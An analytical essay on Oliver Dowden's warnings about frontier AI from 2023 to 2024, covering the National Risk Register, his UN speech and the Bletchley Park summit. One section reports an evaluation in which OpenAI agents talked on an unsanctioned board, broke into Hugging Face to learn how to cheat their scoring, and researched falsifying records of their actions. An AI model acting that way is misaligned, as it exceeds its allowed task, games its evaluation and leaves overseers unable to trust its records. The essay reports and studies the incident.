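# Oliver Dowden's warnings about frontier AI as UK Deputy Prime Minister, 2023–24

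## Dowden's post and his warnings about AI and national security

Oliver Dowden is a British Conservative politician who was Deputy Prime Minister of the United Kingdom under Rishi Sunak from 21 April 2023 to 5 July 2024. In that post he warned that artificial intelligence would make hackers and terrorists more capable, and in September 2023 he told the United Nations General Assembly that regulation was falling behind the technology. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, not Dowden, was responsible for AI policy, and he dealt with AI mostly as a security problem.

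His career partly explains this. As digital secretary in July 2020, he announced that equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer, would have to come out of Britain's 5G network by 2027. Sunak brought him back into the cabinet in October 2022 as Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, an old title now given to a senior minister in the Cabinet Office. In February 2023 Sunak made him head of that department, which coordinates the rest of Whitehall and plans for emergencies. When Dominic Raab resigned as deputy prime minister that April, Dowden succeeded him and continued to run the Cabinet Office.

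In his *CyberUK speech* in Belfast, two days before the promotion, Dowden told a conference of security professionals that Sunak had asked him to lead on economic security and national resilience. He announced GovAssure, a yearly check of every department's cyber defences, promised resilience targets for critical national infrastructure by 2025, and publicised an official alert about Russian-aligned groups that wanted to disrupt or destroy British infrastructure. He did not mention AI, but one worry in the speech carries over to what he said about AI four months later. He warned that hacking tools once limited to a handful of powerful states were now for sale, and that the Russian-aligned groups were dangerous partly because they often answered to no government that might restrain them.

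By then AI was hard for any minister to avoid. OpenAI had released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, giving anyone with a browser access to a general-purpose model that could write both letters and code. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, signed by the heads of several leading laboratories, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The British government adopted the term "frontier AI" for the most capable current general-purpose models and those about to follow. It set up the Frontier AI Taskforce, led by the technology investor Ian Hogarth, to test them, and announced that Britain would host an international summit on AI safety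 before the end of the year.

### AI in the National Risk Register

In August 2023, on a visit to the Dogger Bank wind farm in the North Sea, Dowden launched a new edition of the National Risk Register, the public version of the government's classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country. It was the first edition to include AI, Tech Monitor reported.

The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2023) lists 89 risks, all of them "acute", meaning discrete events that may need an emergency response, such as a flood or a bombing. For each one, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version of the event that they consider plausible. They score its likelihood from 1 to 5, over two years for malicious acts and five years for accidents and natural hazards, with 5 meaning a chance above 25 per cent. They also score its impact out of 5, and on two of the published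 indicators a 5 means more than 1,000 deaths or costs in the tens of billions of pounds. Cyber attacks on infrastructure, averaged as a group, had a moderate impact and a likelihood of 5 to 25 per cent. Each risk has an owner, a department or other public body that has to assess it.

None of this applies to chronic risks, which the government defined as "long-term challenges that gradually erode our economy, community, way of life" or national security. It had removed them from the classified assessment in 2022, so it left them out of the public edition too. It promised a separate process for them and printed short notes on a few examples, including AI, climate change, antibiotic resistance and organised crime.

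The notes on AI are thin. The UK government wrote that advances in AI had "a number of implications spanning chronic and acute risks". The two it gave were more misinformation and disinformation and, if Britain handled the technology badly, a less competitive economy. The rest covers the benefits of AI, the Taskforce, the coming summit and a plan for a central team to monitor AI risks. The notes don't cover hacking, terrorism or loss of control (people no longer being able to direct, correct or stop an AI system). Dowden's signed *Foreword* has one sentence on AI, which mentions opportunities and "a number of risks".

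Timing probably accounts for some of this. Officials finished the underlying assessment in autumn 2022, and ChatGPT came out on 30 November that year, so the scores can hardly have reflected it. AI also looks like a late addition, because the notes introduce their examples as chronic risks from earlier editions, and AI was not one.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank that works on extreme risks, quickly noticed that the register left AI out of the acute risks, even though the government itself had written that AI's effects were both acute and chronic. This was the first of ten criticisms in CLTR's *Response to the National Risk Register 2023*. CLTR's examples of sudden harm were accidents, cyber attacks and disinformation that AI makes worse. It welcomed the register's greater openness (the 2020 edition had covered only 38 risks) and the planned monitoring team.

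The government has a reasonable reply to this objection, at least for cyber attacks. The register lists events, and AI is a cause. A hospital whose computers are down needs the same emergency plan whether a person or a model wrote the malicious code, and officials say they plan for consequences that many causes share. A separate entry for AI-assisted hacking would partly count the same event twice. But the reply works only if someone raises the score for cyber attacks when AI makes them easier, and in 2023 the government published nothing to show that anyone had. The reply also fails for loss of control, because none of the register's 89 scenarios began with an AI system acting against its operators' wishes.

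Labour, in office from July 2024, kept AI classified as a chronic risk in the January 2025 edition, which again covers 89 risks, according to the Business Continuity Institute's *Navigating Risks in 2025* (2025). In July 2025, the Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science published a separate assessment of 26 chronic risks. Its four pages on AI deal mainly with frontier AI.

The pages on AI in the UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* are much closer to Dowden's public warnings than anything in the register he launched. According to the analysis, misuse of AI lowers the barrier to entry for new attackers, and easy access to open-source models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify, could empower "less sophisticated malicious actors". The *Chronic Risks Analysis* links AI to cyber attacks, fraud, organised crime and the design of biological weapons. It gives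 no likelihood or impact score, on the ground that such estimates work poorly for lasting, systemic problems. It warns that AI may outpace safety measures but describes no case in which people lose control of a system.

Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, raised that omission in Parliament in February 2026, when he asked in a written question whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios (Mohamed and Jarvis, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Dan Jarvis, the Cabinet Office minister who answered, did not say whether it would. He said that the government kept all risks under review and that AI was already in the 2025 edition as a chronic risk.

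The next edition, published on 14 July 2026, contains 95 risks and still lists AI as a chronic risk. The new entries described in the government's accompanying guide include a cyber attack on the water supply, an attack on data infrastructure and a broad "digital resilience failure" modelled on the worldwide IT outage of July 2024, but no loss-of-control scenario. On hacking, though, the government has conceded much of what the think tank asked for. AI can launch cyber attacks automatically and make them faster, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), and departments must now show, at every update, how chronic risks such as AI feed into the acute events they are responsible for. The scores for cyber attacks should therefore reflect AI by now, but it is impossible to tell from the guide by how much.

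### "You can shortcut hacking by AI"

Dowden was much blunter than his register. In an interview with The Times that August, he called AI "a total revolution that is coming" and said it would be faster and more extensive than the industrial revolution or the internal combustion engine. Much of the interview was optimistic. STV News reported in *AI 'will have a more significant impact than industrial revolution'* that he expected AI to take over the boring parts of jobs, pointed out that the Home Office already used it on asylum claims, and promised that ministers would never hand their decisions to it. He expected the economy to restructure and thought the government should help people through the change.

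Dowden warned that terrorists could use AI to learn more about dangerous material and that hackers could use it to save themselves work. "You can shortcut hacking by AI," he said. "Disaffected people exist already," he told the paper, and AI "proliferates" the kind of things they can do.

Dowden's claim was about capability. He argued that AI would enable more of the people who already had a grudge to act on it, not that it would make more people want to attack Britain or invent attacks nobody had seen. The warning is fairly modest, and it is testable because it implies more attacks, quicker attacks, and attackers with less skill than was previously needed. It covers only misuse by people, one of the three dangers he later set out, and leaves out accidents and AI systems that pursue their own aims. He also cautioned that "We need to be careful not to overstate these things" and said the government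 should proceed "on an evential basis".

Dowden's own example shows why the caution was needed, because it involved a capable state and, as far as anyone has shown, no AI. His 2023 interview appeared in the week when the Electoral Commission disclosed that intruders had got into its systems, and he called that breach "precisely" the kind of threat ministers had been warning about. The intruders first got in during 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT existed. In March 2024 Dowden told the Commons that a Chinese state-affiliated actor was responsible.

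Dowden also spoke about states in April 2024, in a speech on economic security at Chatham House, the London foreign policy institute. By then he ran the screening of foreign investment under the National Security and Investment Act, and he said he made "dozens of decisions every day" on whether to examine a deal. The government had reviewed over 1,700 notifications and issued 20 final orders. He proposed to look at outbound investment too, in case British money was paying for hostile countries' military technology, and said, "I banned Huawei from our 5G networks". The prepared speech, in the transcript that Chatham House published, covers semiconductors, quantum technology and access to sensitive university research, but does not mention AI.

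Dowden's warnings about AI cluster in the months around the summit. He left AI out of two speeches on threats to national security, one given just before he became deputy prime minister and the other near the end of his term, though two speeches are limited evidence.

### Hacking with AI since 2023

The most prominent British test of the hacking warning came on 26 November 2026, when a cyber attack hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays the state pension and most working-age benefits. The department took online services down as a precaution, but payments continued. Peters (2026) reported in *Universal Credit is back online, but the DWP warns of more disruption* that Universal Credit accounts were back by 3 December, though the department warned that access might come and go.

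On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that "we are confirming that it was an AI-enabled attack", citing the speed and nature of the activity. Downing Street was more careful the same day and said only that these features suggested the use of AI tools, as Martin (2026) noted in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*. The government has not said whether AI helped human hackers or ran the intrusion itself, which agency made the judgement, or whom it suspects. It has found no evidence so far that anyone took personal data. Pat McFadden, the Work and Pensions Secretary, called the attack deliberate and malicious. A year earlier, as Cabinet Office minister, he had signed the foreword to the chronic risks assessment that warned of AI-assisted cyber attacks.

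If Burnham is right, the attack supports Dowden's point about speed. It does not yet support his point about disaffected people, because the culprit could as easily be a foreign intelligence service as a teenager.

Better evidence for that half of the warning came in August 2025, when the AI company Anthropic published a report on criminal misuse of its models. One criminal had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to break into networks, sort stolen data and draft ransom demands, and had targeted at least 17 organisations. Another, who very nearly fits Dowden's description, was selling ransomware for between $400 and $1,200 a package and, in Anthropic's judgement, could not have built the core of it without the model's help. Anthropic did not name the victims, so outsiders cannot check the damage, but it could see what its model had been asked to do. The British government has disclosed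 less than that about the attack on the pensions department.

Shortly before the November attack, the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber security, reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks. According to Martin, it stressed that the attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness and that organisations needed to get the basics right. AI was making it easier for hackers to get into systems they could already reach.

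Much of the protection therefore has to come from ordinary defences, which were Dowden's responsibility in 2023 and the reason he launched GovAssure. They have not kept up. In January 2026 the government admitted that its approach to its own cyber security had failed over many years, and that it could not meet its target of protecting every public body against known vulnerabilities by 2030. After the November attack, Burnham ordered a rapid review of every department's defences.

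## The United Nations speech of September 2023

Dowden made his fullest public argument about AI on Friday 22 September 2023, at the annual meeting of the UN General Assembly in New York. He led the British delegation in place of Sunak. Sunak said his schedule kept him away, but critics accused him of snubbing the event, according to LBC's *There is a risk humans could lose control of AI machines* (2023). The UN's copy of the speech is twelve pages long, and all but the first two are about AI.

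Dowden had warned about hackers and terrorists in August. In *Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden's speech to the UN General Assembly* (2023), he named three extreme risks for the coming summit to examine: threats to biosecurity (the protection of people from dangerous germs and toxins), more capable cyber attacks, and "the danger of losing control of the machines themselves". He also said AI could deliver the energy savings needed to beat climate change, raise crop yields, detect diseases and pandemics, manage supply chains, and make businesses and governments more productive. He said every challenge on that year's agenda "could be improved or even solved by AI".

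### Speed, and a forecast about mathematics

Dowden argued that AI was developing so quickly that governments would have to understand it and learn to govern it much faster than they were used to. "In AI time, years are days even hours," he said, and even an annual summit would be too slow.

Dowden used science to illustrate how much might change. He said that anyone who thought the Millennium Prize Problems could be solved should expect frontier AI to help answer some of the great open questions sooner, "in our lifetimes". The Clay Mathematics Institute had named the seven problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each, and mathematicians had solved one by 2023.

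AI played a large part in solving two more within about three years. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had settled the Navier-Stokes problem by showing that the standard equations for fluid flow can break down, with part of an idealised fluid moving infinitely fast. The agents needed 88 hours, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out. He had worked out the proof with the company's model Claude and published it as 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

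People still mattered in both cases. OpenAI's agents relied heavily on a strategy developed by two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and Alpöge guided Claude for months. Torres (2026) adds in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that the computer checks show the proof is right without explaining it. Dowden's forecast was still correct, and he made it early. Mathematics is an unusually easy place to test such a forecast because a computer can check the answer, which is not possible for his promises about crops or the climate.

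### The race

Dowden then rejected slowing down. "I do not believe we can hold back the tide," he said, clearly referring to the experts who had asked for a pause that spring. He said a "globally competitive race" had begun, and companies and countries would push as far and as fast as they could. The companies' stated aim, he said, was superintelligence, AI that surpasses people "in every possible way".

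Dowden slightly overstated the last point. OpenAI's official goal was artificial general intelligence, which the company defines as AI that can outperform humans at most economically valuable work (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). That is a lower bar than superintelligence. But OpenAI had also said in July 2023 that superintelligence could arrive within the decade, so his claim had some basis.

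The bigger problem is that his conclusion doesn't follow from the race. A race gives each competitor a reason not to slow down alone, but it doesn't show that they couldn't slow down together. Rivals have sometimes managed this. In 1972, during the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap their missile launchers. Dowden could hardly say that agreement on AI was impossible, because the rest of his speech appealed for international agreement. He gave no reason why governments could agree on how to contain the risks but not on how fast to develop the technology.

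People inside the companies have since made this case. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), they included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the laboratories' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by competing whatever the other does, though both would do better if they cooperated.

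The signatories of the open letter that thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* agreed with Dowden that no company or country wanted to slow down alone. They also wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace, but they asked the US government to support an international effort to build them.

There are serious reasons to think an agreement would be hard to reach and enforce. Axios reported fears in Washington and the laboratories that an American slowdown would give China the lead, and put the share of the stock market tied to AI at roughly 40 per cent. Open-weight models also put advanced capabilities beyond the control of any one company or government. Dowden made a much stronger claim, that there was "no future" without extraordinary progress. This was right as a prediction for the next three years, but governments never seriously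 tried the alternative.

### Systems their makers cannot explain

Dowden went on to say that many people argued AI was like no other technology because its creators did not know how it worked and could not predict what it would do. This argument has a sound basis, since developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers until its answers improve, and nobody writes the resulting procedure by hand. Dowden said the main risks would therefore come from misuse (people using AI to do harm), misadventure (accidents) or misalignment (AI pursuing aims that conflict with human ones).

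The reasoning behind the "therefore" works for accidents and misalignment, since it is hard to rule out behaviour you can't predict, but it works less well for misuse. A criminal can misuse a tool that its makers understand perfectly. Poor understanding adds to the danger mainly because developers may not know how their model could help an attacker. Dowden also spoke of "agentic" frontier AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own, as something that already "surpasses our collective intelligence, and defies our understanding", although no such system existed in 2023.

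The clearest test of this warning so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking skill. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the non-profit evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were exchanging messages on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem to have wanted mainly to learn how the scoring software worked so that they could cheat it. They also researched ways to falsify the records of their actions.

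The incident fits two of Dowden's categories. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, which is misadventure, but agents also recognised that the attack lay outside their task and joined it anyway, which looks like misalignment. Control failed for a few days but was not permanently lost, and the activity wound down after many of the agents' runs ended. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot".

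"Defies our understanding" is only half right, though. The investigators could work out much of what the agents were doing, and why, from the agents' written reasoning. But they had more than 70,000 messages and files and over a thousand very long transcripts, which was too much to read themselves, so they had to give much of the reading to AI tools that they described as often unreliable.

### "This expert consensus"

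Dowden expected some listeners to dismiss all this as science fiction. He answered them by quoting the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction, and said that governments would ignore "this expert consensus" at their citizens' peril. (The Financial Times printed the sentence as if it were his own.)

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the people who wrote the standard textbook on AI, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. The statement did not represent a consensus, and the organisers did not claim that it did. In the Center's *Statement on AI Risk*, they wrote of a "growing number" of experts and public figures.

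Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio. He did not sign, and called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous", as Taylor (2023) reported in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and co-founder of Coursera, was "struggling to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk for our extinction", according to Fox Business' *Coursera co-founder Andrew Ng argues AI poses no 'meaningful risk'*. Ng then sought out people who held the opposite view but remained unpersuaded, and wrote in his newsletter, The Batch (2023), that sensational claims about extinction would do serious harm.

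The signatories did not all mean the same thing. Durrani (2023) noted in *Regulating AI will slow the pace of science* that the astronomer Martin Rees later said he was less worried about a superintelligent takeover than about other dangers. The security expert Bruce Schneier had second thoughts within days, writing in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023), "I should also learn not to sign on to group statements." The statement gives no probability, so someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% and someone who put it at 50% could both sign it.

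One of LeCun's reasons was that "if you realise it's not safe you just don't build it," as BOOM reported in *'Preposterously Ridiculous': Meta AI Scientist Calls Fear Of AI Baseless*. Dowden's account of the race is a counterargument, because a company that finds its system unsafe still has rivals who may go ahead. The evidence since then is mixed. Axios reported that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier work after the Hugging Face attack, but by then its agents had already broken into another company.

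Dowden did not need an expert consensus to make his case. He told the assembly to "insure" against AI's harms, and people buy insurance against events they think unlikely. A large group of qualified people who take the danger seriously is enough to justify testing and preparation. He could have said that the experts were divided, which would have been more accurate and nearly as persuasive.

### Writing the rules in time

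Dowden's main conclusion was that the speed and unpredictability of AI required governments to develop regulation "in a parallel process with the technological progress". They had usually relied on "retrospective regulation", writing rules once a technology had spread and its harms had appeared. In an interview with the Financial Times that week, he gave social media as the example to avoid, because governments had regulated it too slowly. "We cannot do it after the event with AI; that option doesn't exist," he said.

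Dowden had himself published the draft Online Safety Bill as digital secretary in May 2021. Parliament passed the bill on 19 September 2023, three days before his speech and seventeen years after Facebook opened to the general public.

Still, Parliament did eventually act on social media, so acting late was possible, though the delay did harm. The same is probably true of AI-assisted fraud or deepfakes, where a government can watch the harm develop and then legislate. Acting afterwards fails completely only if the first disaster is too large to recover from, such as an engineered pandemic or a system that nobody can stop. Dowden's case for parallel regulation is therefore strong for extreme risks and much weaker for everyday ones, and he did not distinguish between them.

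Writing rules in advance is also difficult in practice, because legislators need some idea of what they are regulating, and Dowden had just said that even the developers could not predict what their systems would do. To address this, he said lawmakers should bring in developers, experts and academics to help them understand the risks early.

The European Union's experience shows how hard that is. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for an AI Act had no specific rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, and legislators had to add them later. In September 2023, the European Parliament, which had adopted its position in June, was still negotiating a common text with the member states. They reached a deal that December, and the act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025. An Associated Press report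 of Dowden's speech, carried by Newsday (2023), wrongly said that the EU had already "passed" the regulations, perhaps because the reporter mistook the June vote for the final one.

Dowden was right that regulation was falling behind. China was a partial exception, since its rules on generative AI had taken effect in August 2023, but they dealt largely with content and did little to cover the dangers he described. Britain had no AI law of its own, and *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes its approach as less cautious than the EU's.

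### Who checks the companies

Dowden praised the companies' voluntary safety commitments but said they "must not mark their own homework". He said only nation states could reassure people that "the most significant national security concerns have been allayed". (This sentence is scrambled in the transcript on the British government's website but in order in the United Nations copy.) His example was the Frontier AI Taskforce, which had £100 million of public money and brought AI researchers such as Bengio and Paul Christiano together with the head of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The taskforce was building the capacity for external red-teaming, in which people outside a company try to make its model behave dangerously. Dowden wanted the taskforce to become permanent.

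He did not explain why only states could do this. The best reason is probably secrecy, because judging whether a model gives real help with a biological weapon may require classified knowledge that no company should have. For other questions, "only" is too strong, since the most detailed independent account of the Hugging Face attack came from METR, which is not a government body.

But the way METR got its information supports Dowden's worry about companies marking their own homework. OpenAI invited the investigators in, hosted them for six days and could remove non-public information from their report. They took no payment and stood by their conclusions, but admitted that while writing the report they had considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future. Dowden's testers would have had the same problem, because he asked for no legal power to inspect models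 and they would have depended on the goodwill of the companies they were checking.

Dowden finally argued that the world needed "a new form of multilateralism" because technology companies and other non-state actors "often have country-sized influence" in AI. He did not say what that would look like. Treaties bind states, and only states can vote in the General Assembly. If companies have that much influence, governments can either control them through national law and then negotiate with one another, or include them in the talks. Dowden seemed to favour the second, since he wanted governments to work "alongside" AI's pioneers. He mentioned the UN, the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, but did not say which should write the rules, and conceded that governments might not yet know "the fora in which we must determine them".

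In the speech, Dowden offered a summit in November, more regular meetings after it and a permanent home for the Taskforce. These could all help governments understand the risks, but none would require companies to do anything. He did not propose a law, a regulator or a treaty.

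## Dowden's part in the Bletchley Park summit

The summit that Dowden had promised the UN took place on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the English country house used by codebreakers in the Second World War. His part was fairly small. Sunak convened the summit and chaired its most senior meeting, and Michelle Donelan, the Science, Innovation and Technology Secretary, opened it. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, and Jonathan Black, a civil servant on leave at Oxford University, prepared it as the Prime Minister's representatives. Dowden canvassed for it abroad, defended its guest list and chaired one discussion on the second day.

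The summit had three main results. On the first day 28 countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration, a general statement of what frontier AI is, what risks it poses and how countries might work together. On the second day the countries backed a scientific report on frontier AI, to be chaired by Yoshua Bengio, and a smaller group of governments agreed with nine companies that states would help test the next generation of models before release. None of this was binding, and Clifford told MPs a week later that the companies could in theory "renege and walk away from it tomorrow", according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). Singer (2024), in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, nevertheless called the results "powerful", because the United States and China had signed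 the same text. ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* was harsher, partly because Yi Zeng, a Chinese AI researcher, was still appealing for a network of safety institutes after countries had signed the Declaration. That is weak evidence, since a scientist can welcome an agreement and want more. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) gives the criticism better support. It shows that participants put off their more ambitious ideas, such as turning voluntary commitments into law or making developers prove that a model is safe before they deploy it.

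The testing agreement came closest to what Dowden had asked for in New York. Clifford told MPs that governments had to be involved because companies know too little about the most extreme threats and are in a hurry. OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, but it had no serious rival at the time, and Clifford expected heavy commercial pressure to release the next model sooner. British officials asked only for the kind of access the public would later have, not for the models' weights (their trained parameters).

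### Canvassing in New York and Washington

Dowden did much of his work for the summit in September 2023. He hosted a meeting of digital ministers in New York and went to Washington for the Global Emerging Technology Summit. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank chaired by former Google head Eric Schmidt, ran the one-day conference. Its *Summit Agenda* lists a twenty-minute onstage conversation between Dowden and SCSP's president, Ylli Bajraktari, just before a recorded message from Antony Blinken, the US Secretary of State, but gives no topic for the conversation.

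It was a good audience for someone promoting an AI summit. Chuck Schumer, then the leader of the US Senate, spoke soon after Dowden. Later speakers included OpenAI's head of global affairs and Dragoș Tudorache, who was helping to steer the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament. The audience was also worried about China, and the day began with recorded remarks from the chairman of the US House committee on the Chinese Communist Party.

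It is hard to judge how much difference Dowden made. The United States sent its vice-president, Kamala Harris, and the EU sent Ursula von der Leyen, but several G7 leaders stayed away. Sunak, Donelan, Clifford and Black were also lobbying.

### The dispute over inviting China

The British government first described the summit as a meeting of "like-minded countries" and then invited China. Many Conservatives objected. They had recently learned that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher in March on suspicion of spying for Beijing (prosecutors dropped the case in 2025).

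In New York, Dowden defended inviting China, telling the Financial Times, "I don't think we can have meaningful multilateralism without engaging with China." He said he was "totally clear" about what China meant for national security, and that Britain should engage with less liberal countries despite its differences with them. On 26 October he told the BBC that Beijing had accepted, but that the government would "wait to see everyone who actually turns up", according to LBC's *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden* (2023). He had reason to be careful, because the United States had just tightened its controls on the sale of advanced AI chips to China, and Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) suggested that Beijing was leaving itself room to withdraw at the last minute.

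Former prime minister Liz Truss wrote to Sunak, urging him to cancel China's invitation. In the letter, quoted in *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together* (2023), she said Beijing saw AI as "a means of state control and a tool for national security". She argued that such concerns had been a significant factor in Dowden's decision to remove Huawei from the 5G network and should also have guided the guest list.

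The comparison with Huawei is weaker than it looks. Huawei's equipment would have sat inside the British phone network for years, leaving the country dependent on a supplier that Beijing could put pressure on. A vice-minister's attendance at a conference gives Beijing no comparable leverage. Britain kept China out of the detailed talks on testing models for dangerous abilities. Truss would have had a much better case if Britain had planned to let Chinese officials into them, since a good test of whether a model can help with cyber attacks could also teach an attacker something.

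Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, spoke at the opening session and shared the stage with Gina Raimondo, the US Commerce Secretary. The Chinese companies Alibaba and Tencent also sent representatives. China signed the Declaration, and its delegation called for developing countries to have a bigger say in governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*. Wu said that all nations had the right to develop and use AI. Henshall (2023) reported in *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* that Bill Drexel, of the Center for a New American Security, took this as a complaint about the American chip controls.

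On the second day, however, Wu did not appear at the public events or in the group photograph, and British officials would not explain why. The next day his ministry said that he had attended a ministerial meeting, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting Even Though UK Did Not Acknowledge*. Dowden had hinted at the reason for the secrecy on 1 November, when he told Bloomberg TV that some sessions were for like-minded countries, "so it might not be appropriate for China to join".

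Clifford later told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that there were two sets of meetings on 2 November. Donelan chaired one for ministers from all 28 countries, including China, which backed the scientific report. Sunak chaired the other, on safety testing, for the G7, Singapore, South Korea, Australia and the companies. Reuters had reported that China did not agree to the testing proposal, but Clifford said there had been no disagreement, because Britain had never meant to include China in that session. He said this was because Chinese AI companies had no customers abroad and Western ones had none in China, so they were "in two separate universes".

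That position was reasonable in 2023 but no longer is. The best downloadable models now come from China. People in Britain can run them at home, and the Bletchley testing agreement did not cover the companies that make them.

Experts who commented at the time mostly supported the invitation but disagreed about how much it could achieve. Jeffrey Ding, of George Washington University, told Henshall that it mattered because China and the United States were the two major developers of frontier models. Drexel replied, in effect, that one signature changed little while America was waging "something close to economic war" on China. Robert Trager, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, was more hopeful, pointing out that the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1968 to limit the spread of nuclear weapons despite their poor relations.

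A year later, Singer judged the invitation "politically challenging but ultimately correct". He noted that Chinese leaders had repeatedly praised Bletchley, and that Premier Li Qiang and Foreign Minister Wang Yi had called for measures to prevent loss of control. This doesn't show that the summit changed minds in Beijing, because some prominent Chinese scientists were already worried. One of them, Andrew Yao, had co-written a paper calling for tighter regulation a week before the summit. Still, Dowden was probably right about the invitation. Britain gave up little by making it, and without it the Declaration would have lacked one of the two countries that mattered most.

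### The roundtable on priorities to 2028

On 2 November Dowden chaired a discussion called "Priorities for international attention on AI over the next 5 years to 2028". The UK government's account of it, in *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), makes five points in fewer than 200 words.

Officials wrote that AI offered enormous opportunities, and that addressing the risks would help everyone share in them. They said AI was already improving public services, medicine and the response to climate emergencies, but people needed to trust that others were using it ethically. They wanted governments to invest in skills for the public and their own staff, and to involve academics and civil society. They mentioned the new AI Safety Institute once, under skills. They did not mention biological weapons, cyber attacks or loss of control, the three extreme risks that Dowden had six weeks earlier asked the summit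 to examine.

The document lists themes without names or any record of who said what, so it can't show whether anyone in the room raised the extreme risks. It also doesn't show whether Wu attended, since Dowden's roundtable was in neither of the two sets of meetings that Clifford described. The organisers had put the extreme risks on the first day's programme, which opened with a roundtable on the misuse of frontier AI, according to the UK government. The government's summary of the whole summit recorded that participants found misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability "particularly pressing". A week before the summit, the Government Office for Science had also published a paper concluding that there was not enough evidence to rule out an existential threat from AI, as LBC reported.

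The emphasis also fits half of what Dowden had told the UN. He asked countries to give equal attention to opportunities and risks, and he wanted the summit to consider how safe AI could serve the public good.

The account of a session that Donelan chaired the same day is only slightly longer than the summary of Dowden's, but it contains a specific warning that AI makes disinformation easier to produce, with many elections due the following year, and a call for rapid action. A lack of space therefore doesn't explain the omission. Dowden's session was supposed to be about priorities, but its five points are not ranked and give no country anything to do by 2028. Officials said they had discussed the points with the chairs, so Dowden presumably had a chance to ask for a sentence on the dangers he had described in New York. The official summary of the one discussion he led contains none of his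 main warnings, though it can't show what he thought.

### "A very high bar" for open source

Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that open-source AI was one of the hardest subjects for summit participants to agree on. Supporters want people to be able to inspect and adapt powerful models, and they don't want a few American companies to control them. Opponents answer that releasing a dangerous model is "irreversible proliferation", because nobody can take it back.

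Dowden leaned towards the supporters of open source. He told Politico that week that there was "a very high bar" to any restriction on it. One of his reasons was economic. He said he saw tiny start-ups becoming billion-dollar companies within months "off the back of open source". He also wanted AI to reach developing countries (Wodecki, 2023, *5 Takeaways from the UK's AI Safety Summit*). This matched his UN speech, where he had called AI a potential "democratising tool, open to everyone". Sunak later promised "a very high bar for any restrictions on open source" (Computing, *How the UK can stay one move ahead in AI policy chess*), so the government either already shared Dowden's view or came to share it.

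Wendy Hall, a British computer scientist who attended the summit, found no real consensus in her roundtables. She compared the arguments for open source to "saying anyone can have a gun". But she thought a ban would give all the power to the big companies, and she did not think the dilemma was easy to solve.

Dowden had a particular reason to worry about open-source models, because he had warned in August that AI would increase what disaffected people could do. Such people can run an open-source model on their own computers, where no company sees their requests or can close their accounts. They can also train it further to remove its safeguards. Anthropic was able to catch criminals using Claude in 2025 only because they were using its service. Dowden acknowledged the general problem at the UN, where he said that a technology everyone can use "can also be used for ill", but he didn't explain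 how that fitted with his support for open source.

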